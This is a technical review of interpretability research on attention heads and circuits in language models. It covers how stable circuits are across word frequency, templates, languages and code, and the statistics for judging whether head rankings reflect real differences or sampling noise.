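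### Different words in one template

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits that looked different but could largely replace one another. They kept the template fixed and varied how common its words were in the training data. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, using four bands of word frequency and one mixed set, and repeated each search three times with new words.

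To test whether the circuits worked differently, they started from the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the connections found for only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the condition the added connections came from. In Pythia-410M, for example, the average gain on the other conditions was 0.434 and the gain on the original condition was 0.450, an efficiency of 96%.

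| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different bands overlapped with a Jaccard index of only 0.366, but repeating the search on the same band gave an index almost as low. Connections that seemed specific to one band helped nearly as much on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the model can do the task by several routes and that small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

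Whole circuits were less interchangeable than these connections. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits found on the more common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were also larger, which may explain the difference. The difference mostly reversed when the researchers repeated the study on agreement, where circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger.

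A test like this could miss real differences, so the researchers checked it on small transformers they had trained to follow two rules. One cue told the model to copy from the prompt, and another told it to answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations showed that in six of these models, copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

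### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about what different circuits mean, but they varied different things. One replaced common words with rare ones, which leaves every word's role and position unchanged. The other used new sentence structures, which can change which word the model has to use and how far that word's information has to move.

These two studies are the closest comparison because both tested agreement in Pythia-160M. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied word frequency within one template. The Jaccard index was 0.69 between circuits from different frequency bands and 0.71 between circuits from repeated searches on the same band, and transfer efficiency was 99%. The other researchers varied the template and found different circuits for different templates. Word frequency therefore seems to matter much less than sentence structure, although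 the studies also used different search methods and agreement prompts.

The near-zero overlap between the two groups in GPT-2 small is unlikely to be an accident of the search, because circuits within each group overlapped substantially. It is still weak evidence for two separate mechanisms, because Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that circuits can share few connections and still perform the same function, and the template study reports a swap for only one pair of prompts. Swapping circuits systematically between the groups would show whether the model handles them differently. Neither circuit worked on the other variant in seven of the 136 pairs tested earlier, which suggests that complete failure is possible but uncommon.

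Neither study shows how the ranking of whole heads would change, and that ranking could stay the same while the connections between heads change. Suppose one circuit runs from component A through head H to component C, and another runs from B through H to D. The circuits share no connections, so their Jaccard index is zero, but removing H breaks both. Franco and colleagues observed something similar on IOI, where heads received different signals depending on the form of the prompt.

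Results from the word-frequency study also suggest that whole heads are more stable than connections. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with an induction attention pattern were in the core shared by every condition. Connections specific to one band came disproportionately from heads that attend to the beginning-of-text token or spread their attention widely. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the whole output of every component in the shared core, instead of only the chosen connections, accuracy rose from 0.12–0.62 to 0.51–0.99, depending on the model.

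### From templates to natural sentences

Yao and colleagues found a subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia-1B using only template prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", then tested it on sentences from Wikipedia. The circuit consists of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head, L13H7. Mean-ablating this head alone removed 67% of the model's preference for the correct verb form on the template prompts.

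They mean-ablated the whole circuit and measured how much of the preference disappeared. In a separate test, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from the sentence with the opposite subject number and measured how far the preference moved towards that sentence's preference, where 100% is a complete switch.

| Test sentences | Preference removed by ablation | Shift from copying |
|---|---|---|
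| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit worked almost as well on the Wikipedia sentences as on the template. It also doesn't depend on the subject being the second word. The shift from copying was 81% when a word such as "Apparently" came first and 85% when a phrase such as "At the office" did.

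But adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced the shift to 42%. Eight of the circuit's neurons act at the last word before the verb, and Yao and colleagues suspect that they work only when that word is part of a noun phrase. L13H7 may still work in these sentences, but the test covered only the circuit as a whole.

The Wikipedia sentences are also less varied than ordinary text. All 80 begin with "The" and stop just before the verb, as in "The origins of Imagism", where the next word is "are". Most have a prepositional phrase after the subject, like the template. The researchers removed the preceding text and changed past-tense verbs to the present. The result shows that the circuit handles natural wording, but not whether it handles agreement in questions, long sentences or the middle of a page.

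Induction heads identified on artificial sequences can also matter on natural text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identified four such heads in the language model OLMoE, then removed them on OpenWebText at points where the next token continues a repeated sequence. This did 7.5 times as much damage to the model's top prediction as removing random heads from the same layers, and 13.5 times as much to the correct token's logit. A similar test on Pythia-410M showed an effect in the same direction.

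Both studies took heads or circuits identified on artificial prompts and checked whether they matter in natural text. This approach misses heads that matter only in natural text, because it tests only those already identified on artificial prompts. Finding the missed heads requires ranking every head on both kinds of text, and published comparisons of that kind seem to be rare. Even tests of circuits on other prompt formats were uncommon in 2024, according to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

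### Ranking every head on both kinds of text

Agreement would be a good behaviour for such an experiment. It occurs constantly in natural text, a parser can find the subject and verb, and the right verb form is usually clear. A researcher could score every head on four sets of prompts:

1. the original template, with a small list of nouns;
2. the same template, filled with nouns from natural sentences;
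3. natural sentences of many structures, cut off before the verb;
4. the sentences from the third set, with the text that preceded them.

In every set, the comparison prompt would change only whether the subject is singular or plural, as Yao and colleagues did with the Wikipedia sentences. If both forms of the noun are single tokens, the two prompts line up token by token, even when the noun is in the middle of a page. The researcher could then use the same replacement method and metric throughout, such as the logit difference between "is" and "are".

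In the fourth set, if earlier text calls the subject "they", the model can use that pronoun instead of the noun to determine that the subject is plural. Changing the noun would then have little effect, and the heads that carry its number would look less important than they are. The researcher could leave out such passages or score them separately.

Comparing neighbouring sets would show what causes a change in a head's rank. If the rank changes between the first two sets, the words are responsible. If it changes between the second and third, the likely cause is sentence structure, and scoring each structure separately would show which ones affect the rank. A change between the third and fourth would point to the surrounding text. Scoring two separate samples of each set would show how much the ranks move by chance.

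The researcher should also remove the heads that rank highest on the first set and measure the damage on the fourth, then do the reverse, which would reveal heads that the template misses. Removing each head and measuring the loss on all tokens of the same pages would show whether that head also has other functions. For example, the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 may also handle years and split words.

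## Heads that matter for one language or one kind of text

A ranking of heads based on English articles may miss heads that matter for other languages or for computer code. Researchers look for such heads by scoring heads separately on each language or kind of text. Comparing the scores is difficult because models split some languages into more tokens than others, are trained on more text in some, and predict some better. Any of these differences can make a head look specific to a language when it isn't.

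### How LAHIS scores a head

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, introduced a score called LAHIS, short for Language Attention Head Importance Scores. It has three steps:

1. On a text in the chosen language, find the slope of the loss L with respect to the switch ξ_h on each head's output, as in the pruning score of Michel and colleagues.
2. If the slope is negative, turning the head up would lower the loss, so keep the size of the slope. Otherwise, record zero.
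3. Average over the texts in that language.

As a formula, for head h and language c:

LAHIS score = average over texts x in c of max(−∂L(x)/∂ξ_h, 0)

This score is a positive-only average, so harm on some texts doesn't cancel help on others. The paper also describes it as the average absolute slope times the share of texts on which the head helps, but the two differ. Suppose the slope is −0.1 (help) on nine texts and +2 (harm) on a tenth. The formula gives 0.09, while the product gives 0.29 × 0.9 = 0.26, mostly because of the one text where the head does harm.

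### Removing each language's own heads

Liu and colleagues computed the scores on Wikipedia for Aya-23-8B (a model built for 23 languages), Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. For each language, they took the top 2% of heads, left out any that were important in every language, and zeroed the rest. In Aya, 2% is about 20 heads. The table gives Aya's perplexity on Wikipedia, with the rise in loss calculated from it:

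| Language | Intact | Random heads off | Own heads off | Rise in loss, own heads (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 | 0.49 |
| Spanish | 4.22 | 4.36 | 6.60 | 0.45 |
| Hindi | 2.89 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 0.34 |
| Portuguese | 11.2 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 0.34 |
| Indonesian | 7.20 | 7.34 | 10.1 | 0.34 |
| Vietnamese | 6.38 | 6.42 | 8.90 | 0.33 |
| Korean | 7.24 | 7.47 | 9.62 | 0.28 |
| Japanese | 8.57 | 8.75 | 10.7 | 0.22 |
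| Greek | 6.66 | 6.78 | 8.04 | 0.19 |
| English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 | 0.16 |

In all three models, removing a language's own heads raised the loss on that language at least five times as much as removing the same number of random heads. This comparison slightly favors LAHIS, because its top heads are mostly in the lower layers, where removing any head may do more damage, while the random heads came from the whole model.

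A better test is to remove the heads that matter for one language and measure the damage to the others. Liu and colleagues did this for every pair of languages and found that performance in almost every language fell most when its own heads were removed. General damage from removing early heads can't explain that pattern.

Removing each language's own heads hurt English the least in all three models (0.16, 0.18 and 0.12 nats). The models were probably trained on more English than anything else, and may have several heads that can do the same job for it. The result could also come from the selection, which left out heads that are important in every language. If those are the main heads the models use for English, the list for English is missing its most important heads.

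### Baseline loss, tokenisation and script

The ranking of languages by damage from head removal depends on whether we use perplexity or loss. Removing Hindi's heads raises its perplexity by only 1.19, the smallest rise of the ten languages, but its rise in loss is the third largest, roughly level with Portuguese's. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the same rise in loss adds more perplexity when the starting perplexity is higher. A rise of 0.1 nats adds 1.18 to Portuguese's perplexity and 0.30 to Hindi's.

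Liu and colleagues report the damage for each pair of languages as a rise in perplexity. These figures can show which set of heads hurts Hindi most, because the baseline is the same for every set. But using them to judge whether the Hindi heads hurt Hindi more than Portuguese is misleading, because an equal rise in loss would look about four times as large in Portuguese.

Converting to nats doesn't remove the effect of tokenisation. Mistral has a lower perplexity than Aya on Greek Wikipedia (2.73 against 6.66), but it answered far fewer Greek reading questions correctly (6.5% against 43.9%). Mistral probably splits Greek words into many small pieces, most of which are easy to predict from the pieces before them. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.1 nats per token, it raises the loss per word by 0.2 nats in a language with two tokens per word and by 0.6 in one with six. Measuring the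 total loss on the same sentences in translation would make the languages easier to compare.

The number of tokens per word rescales every head's effect within a language, so by itself it shouldn't change their order much. But heavy splitting can also make particular heads more important. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, also links the second part of a split word to the first. A head like that would matter more in any language that the tokeniser splits heavily, so it could be mistaken for a head specific to Greek. If Mistral's Greek heads are of this kind, removing them should also hurt performance in other heavily split languages, including those unrelated to Greek.

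Greek, Hindi, Korean and Thai are each the only language in the study with their script, so a head for the Thai alphabet, for example, would look the same as a head for Thai. Script can't fully explain the results, because six of Llama's ten languages use the Latin alphabet, and nearly all the languages still depended most on their own heads. Serbian would make a good test because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a head for the language should matter in both.

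### Heads that every language uses

To find heads that matter in every language, Liu and colleagues took the top 4% of heads for each language in Aya and the top 19% in Llama, then kept those that appeared on every list. This left about 1% of Aya's heads and 5% of Llama's, or roughly a quarter of each list. If each model's ten lists were independent, they would share almost no heads.

They then zeroed these language-general heads and had the models summarise 500 news articles per language. They scored the summaries with BERTScore, which compares a summary with a reference text using a language model's vectors. The average fell 12.3 points for Aya, from 78.5 to 66.2, and 16.7 points for Llama, from 66.3 to 49.6, although the paper's text gives the Llama drop as 19.2. Zeroing the same number of random heads changed the averages by less than a point.

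The damage varied by language. Aya lost 20.4 points in Indonesian but only 1.7 in Hindi, and Llama lost 32.7 in Vietnamese but 5.2 in Portuguese. "Language-general" heads therefore rank high on every language's list, but performance can depend on them much more in some languages than in others.

Some of these heads may not be specific to language processing. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing head L1H23 from instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B lowered average accuracy by 66.1 points in mathematics, 48.7 in programming and 32.6 on general benchmarks. Heads with such broad effects were typically in the first two layers. A head like this would rank high for every language because the model can do very little without it.

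Liu and colleagues also trained switches on the top 2% of heads for each language, this time keeping the language-general ones. Adjusting 14 to 20 numbers raised accuracy on reading questions by about 5 points, versus roughly 1 for random heads. This shows that high-scoring heads are useful, but it isn't evidence of language-specific heads, because the set includes general ones.

### English and Hindi, one head at a time

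Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, also studied Aya-23-8B, compressed to 4-bit precision. Naufil masked 384 heads in the last layers one at a time and asked the model 500 reading questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi. GPT-3.5 judged each answer right or wrong. Naufil then sorted the heads into English-specific, Hindi-specific, language-agnostic and "miscellaneous" heads, which affected neither language.

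The paper gives no error bars or threshold for these labels, so it is worth working out how small an effect the test could detect. Because the questions are the same with and without a head, only answers that change between right and wrong carry information. If a head has no real effect, each change is equally likely to go either way. The table shows the smallest change in accuracy that would be significant at the 5% level, first for one head and then with a Bonferroni correction for testing 384 heads, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/384:

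| Answers that change, out of 500 | One head tested | 384 heads tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 points (9 against 1) | Not detectable |
| 20 | 2.0 points (15 against 5) | 3.6 points (19 against 1) |
| 50 | 3.2 points (33 against 17) | 5.6 points (39 against 11) |

So a single head would have to change accuracy by roughly 4 to 6 points for the test to detect it reliably. Few heads are likely to do that alone. In Aya, removing about 20 of the highest-scoring English heads together raised the loss by only 0.16 nats.

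Noise could also produce many of the labels. Suppose no head has any effect, each mask changes 20 answers at random in each language, and any change in accuracy counts as a contribution. The gains and losses would exactly cancel in 17.6% of cases. About 12 of the 384 heads would show no change in either language, and about 56 would show a change only in English. Naufil lists 12 miscellaneous heads and 31 English-specific ones. The figure of 20 is an assumption, so the match on 12 may be luck, but the counts don't require any specialised heads.

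In one of the paper's examples, masking any one of eight heads, spread over seven layers, changed the model's answer from "insoluble uranium compounds" to "soluble uranium compounds". The intact model was probably almost undecided on that question, so many small disturbances could change its answer.

The two studies of Aya therefore don't contradict each other. Most of the heads that LAHIS scored as important are in lower layers, which Naufil didn't test. Liu and colleagues also removed heads in groups and measured the loss, which responds to changes too small to alter an answer.

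### Retrieval heads in stronger and weaker languages

Retrieval heads help a model copy information from a long text. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) looked for these heads in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. They hid a sentence in a long document, asked the model about it, and counted how often each head attended most strongly to the word the model was copying.

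In Qwen2.5-7B, 57.6% of the heads that passed a low threshold in at least one language passed it in all five. The share was 45.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5. Models estimated to have trained on more non-English text had higher shares, but three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and they differ in other ways. The percentages also depend on the number of languages tested, since adding a language can only remove heads from the common set.

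Patel and colleagues then put the hidden sentence in English and asked for the answer in another language. For answers in English, they put the hidden sentence in Chinese. A "retrieval-transition head" attends to the word in the hidden sentence that corresponds to the word the model is writing. In Qwen, the top 15 retrieval heads and the top 15 retrieval-transition heads had between zero and six heads in common, depending on the language.

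To test the heads, the researchers masked them while the models solved MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. Both the problem and the answer were in the same language. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads masked | English | Chinese | German | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 48.0 |
| 15 random | 72.4 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 28.4 |
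| 15 retrieval | 72.0 | 62.4 | 52.4 | 48.0 |
| 15 retrieval-transition | 21.2 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 19.6 |
| 25 random | 69.2 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 27.2 |
| 25 retrieval | 56.0 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 18.8 |
| 25 retrieval-transition | 3.6 | 5.6 | 15.2 | 2.4 |

Masking retrieval-transition heads severely damaged performance in every language, including English, even though the task involved no translation. The heads also ranked similarly across languages. They seem to matter to the model generally, and their name may describe only part of what they do.

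Masking 25 random heads lowered performance by 20.8 points in Swahili and 4.0 in English. Masking 25 retrieval heads did the most damage in Swahili, at 29.2 points. If we subtract the damage from random heads, however, Swahili depends least on retrieval heads, with a drop of 8.4 points, compared with 13.2 in English, 13.6 in Chinese and 17.2 in German.

Masking the top 15 retrieval heads did not lower the Swahili score, while masking 15 random heads lowered it by 19.6 points, so not all damage hurts a weaker language more. The random set may have included a few heads that matter for Swahili. Averaging over many random sets would show whether Swahili performance is fragile in general or just depends on those heads.

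The pattern also did not appear on MMLU-ProX, a harder multiple-choice test. Removing 25 random heads lowered Llama's score by 0.6 points in Swahili, 1.9 in English and 8.0 in German. This is weak evidence against fragility, because the intact model answered only 13.3% of the Swahili questions correctly, so its score could not drop much.

Masking heads can also lower accuracy by making the model write incoherent text. Patel and colleagues had another model classify Qwen's wrong answers on MMLU-ProX, using questions that Qwen answered correctly with no heads masked but got wrong under both kinds of mask. With retrieval heads masked, 84% of the Swahili failures were incoherent text, compared with 10% of the English ones. Most of the accuracy lost in Swahili on these questions is therefore weak evidence about retrieval.

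### Choosing which language to write

A head that looks specific to English might instead carry information about which language to write in. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for heads of this kind in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their prompts contained five example translations and a new sentence, with no instructions. They made two kinds of comparison prompt:

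- In one, the example translations were correct but in a mixture of other languages, which removed the information about the target language.
- In the other, they were in the right language but had unrelated meanings, which removed the information that the task was translation.

They then copied a head's average output on the original prompts into a run on the comparison prompt, and measured the change in the log probability of the correct next word. They did this at the point in the answer where the predictions from the two prompts differed most.

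In Gemma-3-12B, only five to ten heads stood out, and they were largely the same for all 20 translation directions, to and from English. The heads for the target language and the heads for meaning were mostly different. The top 5% lists for the two groups shared about 23% of their heads (a Jaccard index of 0.13), compared with 5% by chance. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group made the model translate without instructions about as well as it did with them.

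So the same heads can help a model write in French or Japanese, and their output determines which language it uses. This is compatible with LAHIS because the two methods hold different things fixed. In the translation test, both prompts end with the same partial answer, so a head that only helps to finish French words does the same thing in both runs and scores near zero. LAHIS counts that head because it measures the loss on French text. A head that signals the target language in every translation direction would more likely end up in the language-general set.

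Liu and colleagues also found that removing English heads can change the language of the output. When Mistral summarised Vietnamese articles, only 35% of its summaries were in Vietnamese. After they zeroed the top 5% of English heads, every summary was in Vietnamese. The share for Spanish rose from 67% to 100%. They don't report the same test with random heads. The result also doesn't show whether the removed heads help to produce English words or signal that the output should be English.

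In another test, they gave the models two conflicting facts about a person's occupation, each in a different language. Strengthening one language's heads or removing the other's moved the answers towards the first language's fact by about 10 percentage points. They tried several strengths and reported the one with the largest effect, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

### A head that is active on code

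A head can also be active on one kind of text and output almost nothing on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes the mechanism. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. Many heads then put nearly all their weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so their output is also close to zero. The paper calls such a head dormant on that text.

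The first demonstration used small transformers trained on sequences of letters. Most letters followed fixed probabilities, but after any of three trigger letters, the model had to repeat the letter before the trigger. The attention head copied that letter at triggers and attended to the first token everywhere else.

In Llama 2-7B, head L16H25 is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia. Zeroing it raised the loss considerably on code but hardly at all on Wikipedia. A ranking of heads based on Wikipedia would therefore put L16H25 near the bottom. A mixed dataset could also rank it low if little of the text were code.

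The experiment doesn't show which feature of code activates the head. Code has more indentation, brackets and repeated names than Wikipedia articles, and the head might respond to any of these in prose too. Guo and colleagues chose L16H25 because its behaviour was easy to interpret. They say that other heads switch under less obvious conditions.

Some dormant heads don't attend mainly to the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that a head can spread its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors and still write almost nothing. In their 14 models, a test based only on first-token attention missed dormant heads that made up more than 7% of all heads on average. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how many heads are specific to code or any other kind of text.

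Dormant heads may also help explain the damage from random masking in the multilingual study. Patel and colleagues masked a head by setting all its raw attention scores to the same large negative number. Equal scores give equal weights, although they say that this drives the head's attention to zero. If they did exactly what the paper describes, masking a dormant head would make it start writing the average of all the value vectors.

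### Heads for programming

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* looked for programming heads by zeroing random groups of heads and using regression to estimate each head's contribution to accuracy. The researchers scored heads on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and removed the top five from each of six models:

| Model | Change on MBPP (points) | Change on general benchmarks (points) |
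|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −49.0 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −36.0 | −2.2 |

Removing the same heads from Llama-3.1-8B also lowered accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, by about 16 points, so the effect isn't limited to one set of problems. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MBPP and 2.7 on HumanEval.

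The effect may still not be specific to programming. All four general benchmarks are multiple choice, while MBPP requires the model to write a whole answer. Heads that help a model write long answers in the right format would produce the same pattern. Qwen2.5-14B scored exactly zero on MBPP in all three runs, which could mean that it no longer wrote usable answers. Testing the programming heads on mathematics problems with written answers would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

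It is also uncertain which heads matter for programming. Four search methods each produced a list of five programming heads for Llama-3.1-8B, and only L24H31 appeared on all four. With one of the methods, removing the first head lowered the MBPP score by 1.4 points, and removing all five lowered it by 16.0. For mathematics, removing the first head alone lowered the score by 28.1 points. Programming seems to depend less than mathematics on any single head in this model, which would make the ranking of programming heads less stable.

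Many of the same heads may matter for both code and general text. *ALPS* (2025) compared the top 10% of heads for general text, code and mathematics, and found notable overlap between general text and code. One possible reason is that its programming data contained many instructions in ordinary language. A head that processes these instructions would count as important for code even if it played no part in processing the code itself.

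There is also evidence that some components are specific to one programming language, but it comes from MLP neurons rather than attention heads. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), ablating 1,008 Java-specific neurons lowered a model's Java score by 44.4%, while its scores in four other languages changed by between −9.0% and +11.9%. How language-specific the neurons were depended on the model. Ablating Python neurons lowered the JavaScript score by 77.6% in Llama-3.1-8B but had almost no effect on it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

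The evidence that specific heads matter is stronger for a narrower behaviour, the copying of placeholder comments. Code models sometimes write a comment such as "your code here" instead of a solution, especially when a neighbouring function does the same. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) identified the 16 heads that attend most to the neighbouring function when the model starts its answer. Blocking these heads reduced the copying effect by 58%, 28% and 39% in three models. Blocking random sets of 16 heads from the same layers reduced it by at most 4%, so the layers alone can't explain the result.

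## How much disagreement between rankings is sampling noise

A head's score is an average over a limited number of inputs, so scoring the same heads on a fresh sample of the same text gives a somewhat different ranking. A difference between the rankings for two tasks, languages or templates is evidence of a real shift in importance only if it is larger than the difference between rankings from two samples of the same kind.

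### The standard error of a head's score

If a head's per-example effects have a standard deviation of s over n independent inputs, then

standard error of the mean effect = s / √n

With a standard deviation of s = 0.5 nats across 100 inputs, the standard error is 0.05, so a 95% interval extends about 0.1 nats either side of the score. Halving the interval takes four times as many inputs. Two heads scored on the same inputs can be compared by subtracting one effect from the other on each input and using the standard deviation of those differences. This cancels the variation from inputs that make many heads look important at once.

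Tokens from one document aren't independent, because they share a subject, a vocabulary and a style. A head that tracks names may matter throughout a page about one family and hardly at all on the next page. If each document supplies m tokens, and ρ is the correlation between a head's effects on two tokens from the same document, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a sample has 100 tokens from each of 100 documents, and the correlation ρ between tokens in the same document is only 0.05, its 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones. Prompts from the same template are also correlated. With 15 templates and a ρ of 0.5, the sample is equivalent to at most 30 independent prompts, however many new names are used to fill the templates. This limit matters if the researcher wants to generalise beyond those 15 templates.

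In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) scored the 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B at the tokens where the model chooses diagnosis codes for hospital notes. The data contain thousands of these choices but only 100 transcripts, so Saha Roy averaged the effects within each transcript and treated the 100 averages as the sample. The hardware also added noise, with a standard deviation of 0.046 nats across six identical runs, and Saha Roy treats any single measured effect below 0.14 nats as indistinguishable from zero.

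### The bootstrap

Ranks and overlaps have no simple standard error, but the bootstrap works for both. The researcher draws n inputs at random from the original n, with replacement, recalculates every score and the ranking, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates how much the ranking would vary between samples. If the inputs come from documents or templates, the researcher should draw whole documents or templates instead of individual inputs.

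The bootstrap only reuses effects that are already in the sample, so it cannot reveal a rare effect that the sample missed. It is also too coarse for testing hundreds of heads. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001, but a Bonferroni correction for 1,600 heads requires about 0.00003. When Saha Roy tried bootstrap p-values on pure noise, 13 results were significant, so the study uses t-tests instead.

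### Split-half reliability

To find out how much of a ranking is noise, you can split the inputs into two random halves, score every head on each half and correlate the two lists of scores. This correlation is called the split-half reliability. Each document should go entirely into one half, because splitting a document across both inflates the correlation.

Scores from the full dataset are more reliable than scores from half of it. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the improvement:

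reliability of the full dataset = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the split-half reliability. If r is 0.6, the full dataset has a reliability of 0.75.

Few studies report this figure for head scores. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, give it for five models. They removed one component of each head's output, the part that points in the same direction as the head's value vector at the current token, and measured the change in loss on passages of 128 tokens. The last column applies the Spearman–Brown formula to their results:

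| Model | Heads | Passages per half | Split-half reliability | Estimate for both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 64 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 32 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 32 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

If someone scored Pythia-160M's heads this way on 64 passages of news and 64 of fiction, and found a correlation of 0.42 between the two sets of scores, that would not be evidence that news and fiction need different heads, because scores from two samples of the same kind of text agree no better.

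Reliability can be much higher on template prompts. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) zero-ablated whole heads in GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat a sequence of four words. The head rankings from two sets of 100 prompts correlated at 0.974. These prompts differ mainly in their words, so each head probably has a similar effect on all of them. Removing a whole head may also have a larger effect than removing one component. Because the two studies differ in both the prompts they use and what they ablate, neither shows how reliable whole-head ablation is on ordinary text.

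A split-half test can show that a score is reliable, but it can't reveal a coding mistake that affects both halves of the data. Huang tested one such mistake, found in existing software, which zeroes a slice of the attention layer's output after W_O has mixed the heads together. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

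A head's effect can be reliable without being specific to the task. Saha Roy ran the same procedure at random places in the text where the model was not choosing a code, and 591 of the 1,600 heads had statistically significant effects there. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at those places before ranking the heads.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise lowers the correlation between two rankings even when the true importance of every head is the same in both. Suppose each measured score is the head's true score plus a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from the true scores. The errors add to the variance of each list but not to the covariance between the lists, so

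expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

This is the attenuation formula. If both reliabilities are 0.6, two identical true rankings have an expected correlation of only 0.6.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. Suppose the rankings from two halves of dataset A have a correlation of 0.7, those from two halves of dataset B have a correlation of 0.6, and those from a half of A and a half of B have a correlation of 0.45. The estimated true correlation between A and B is 0.45 / √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.69. Bootstrapping the whole calculation gives an interval around this estimate. If the interval includes 1, the data don't show a shift in the ranking between A and B.

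A low correlation between rankings is hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the scores are. Bansal and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 to 0.47 between tasks in OPT-66B. The highest of these would correspond to a true correlation of 0.94 if their scores had a reliability of 0.5, but 0.52 if the reliability were 0.9.

When correcting a correlation for sampling noise, the reliabilities must be for the same amount of data as the correlation. In Pythia-160M, Basavaraj and Kumar found a correlation of 0.149 between a head's effect and how closely its output lines up with its own value vector. They corrected this to 0.231 using half-sample reliabilities, although the 0.149 came from both halves combined. Using the Spearman–Brown estimates of full-sample reliability instead gives about 0.19. They describe their corrected values as a diagnostic, not an estimate of the true correlation.

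The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the two lists are independent of each other and of the true scores. Comparing two metrics on the same prompts breaks this assumption. An unusual prompt can push both scores the same way and make the correlation higher than the formula allows. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes that both formulas are only approximate for rank correlations.

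Ranks and scores can give very different reliabilities when a few heads have most of the effect. Suppose three of a model's 144 heads have a true effect of 1, the others have none, and every score has a standard error of 0.02. The scores from two samples would have an ordinary correlation of about 0.98, because the three heads supply nearly all the variance. The rank correlation would be about 0.06, because the other 141 heads are in random order in each sample.

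A few inputs can also shift a head's mean a lot when its effects are heavy-tailed across inputs. Sheth and colleagues scored each head on three or five separate subsets of their data and took the median. They report that using three subsets instead of one made the rankings steadier, but give no figures. The median can hide a head that matters on only a few inputs if those inputs all fall into one subset.

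### Near-ties and stable leaders

Whether two heads change places depends on the gap between their true scores. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance of measuring them in the wrong order is

Φ(−gap / (√2 × standard error))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard error of 0.01, heads that are 0.001 apart come out in the wrong order 47% of the time, while heads that are 0.05 apart do so about once in 5,000 samples. Most heads in a large model have small effects that are close together, so the middle of the ranking reshuffles freely. The leaders are often much further apart.

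Saha Roy's rankings also agree more on which heads are at the top than on the full order. Recalculating them on 50 transcripts with a corrected gradient method gave rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.68 with the original method, but the top-40 lists shared 30 to 33 heads, compared with one expected by chance. Splitting the full set of transcripts in half changed a ranking about as much as this recalculation did.

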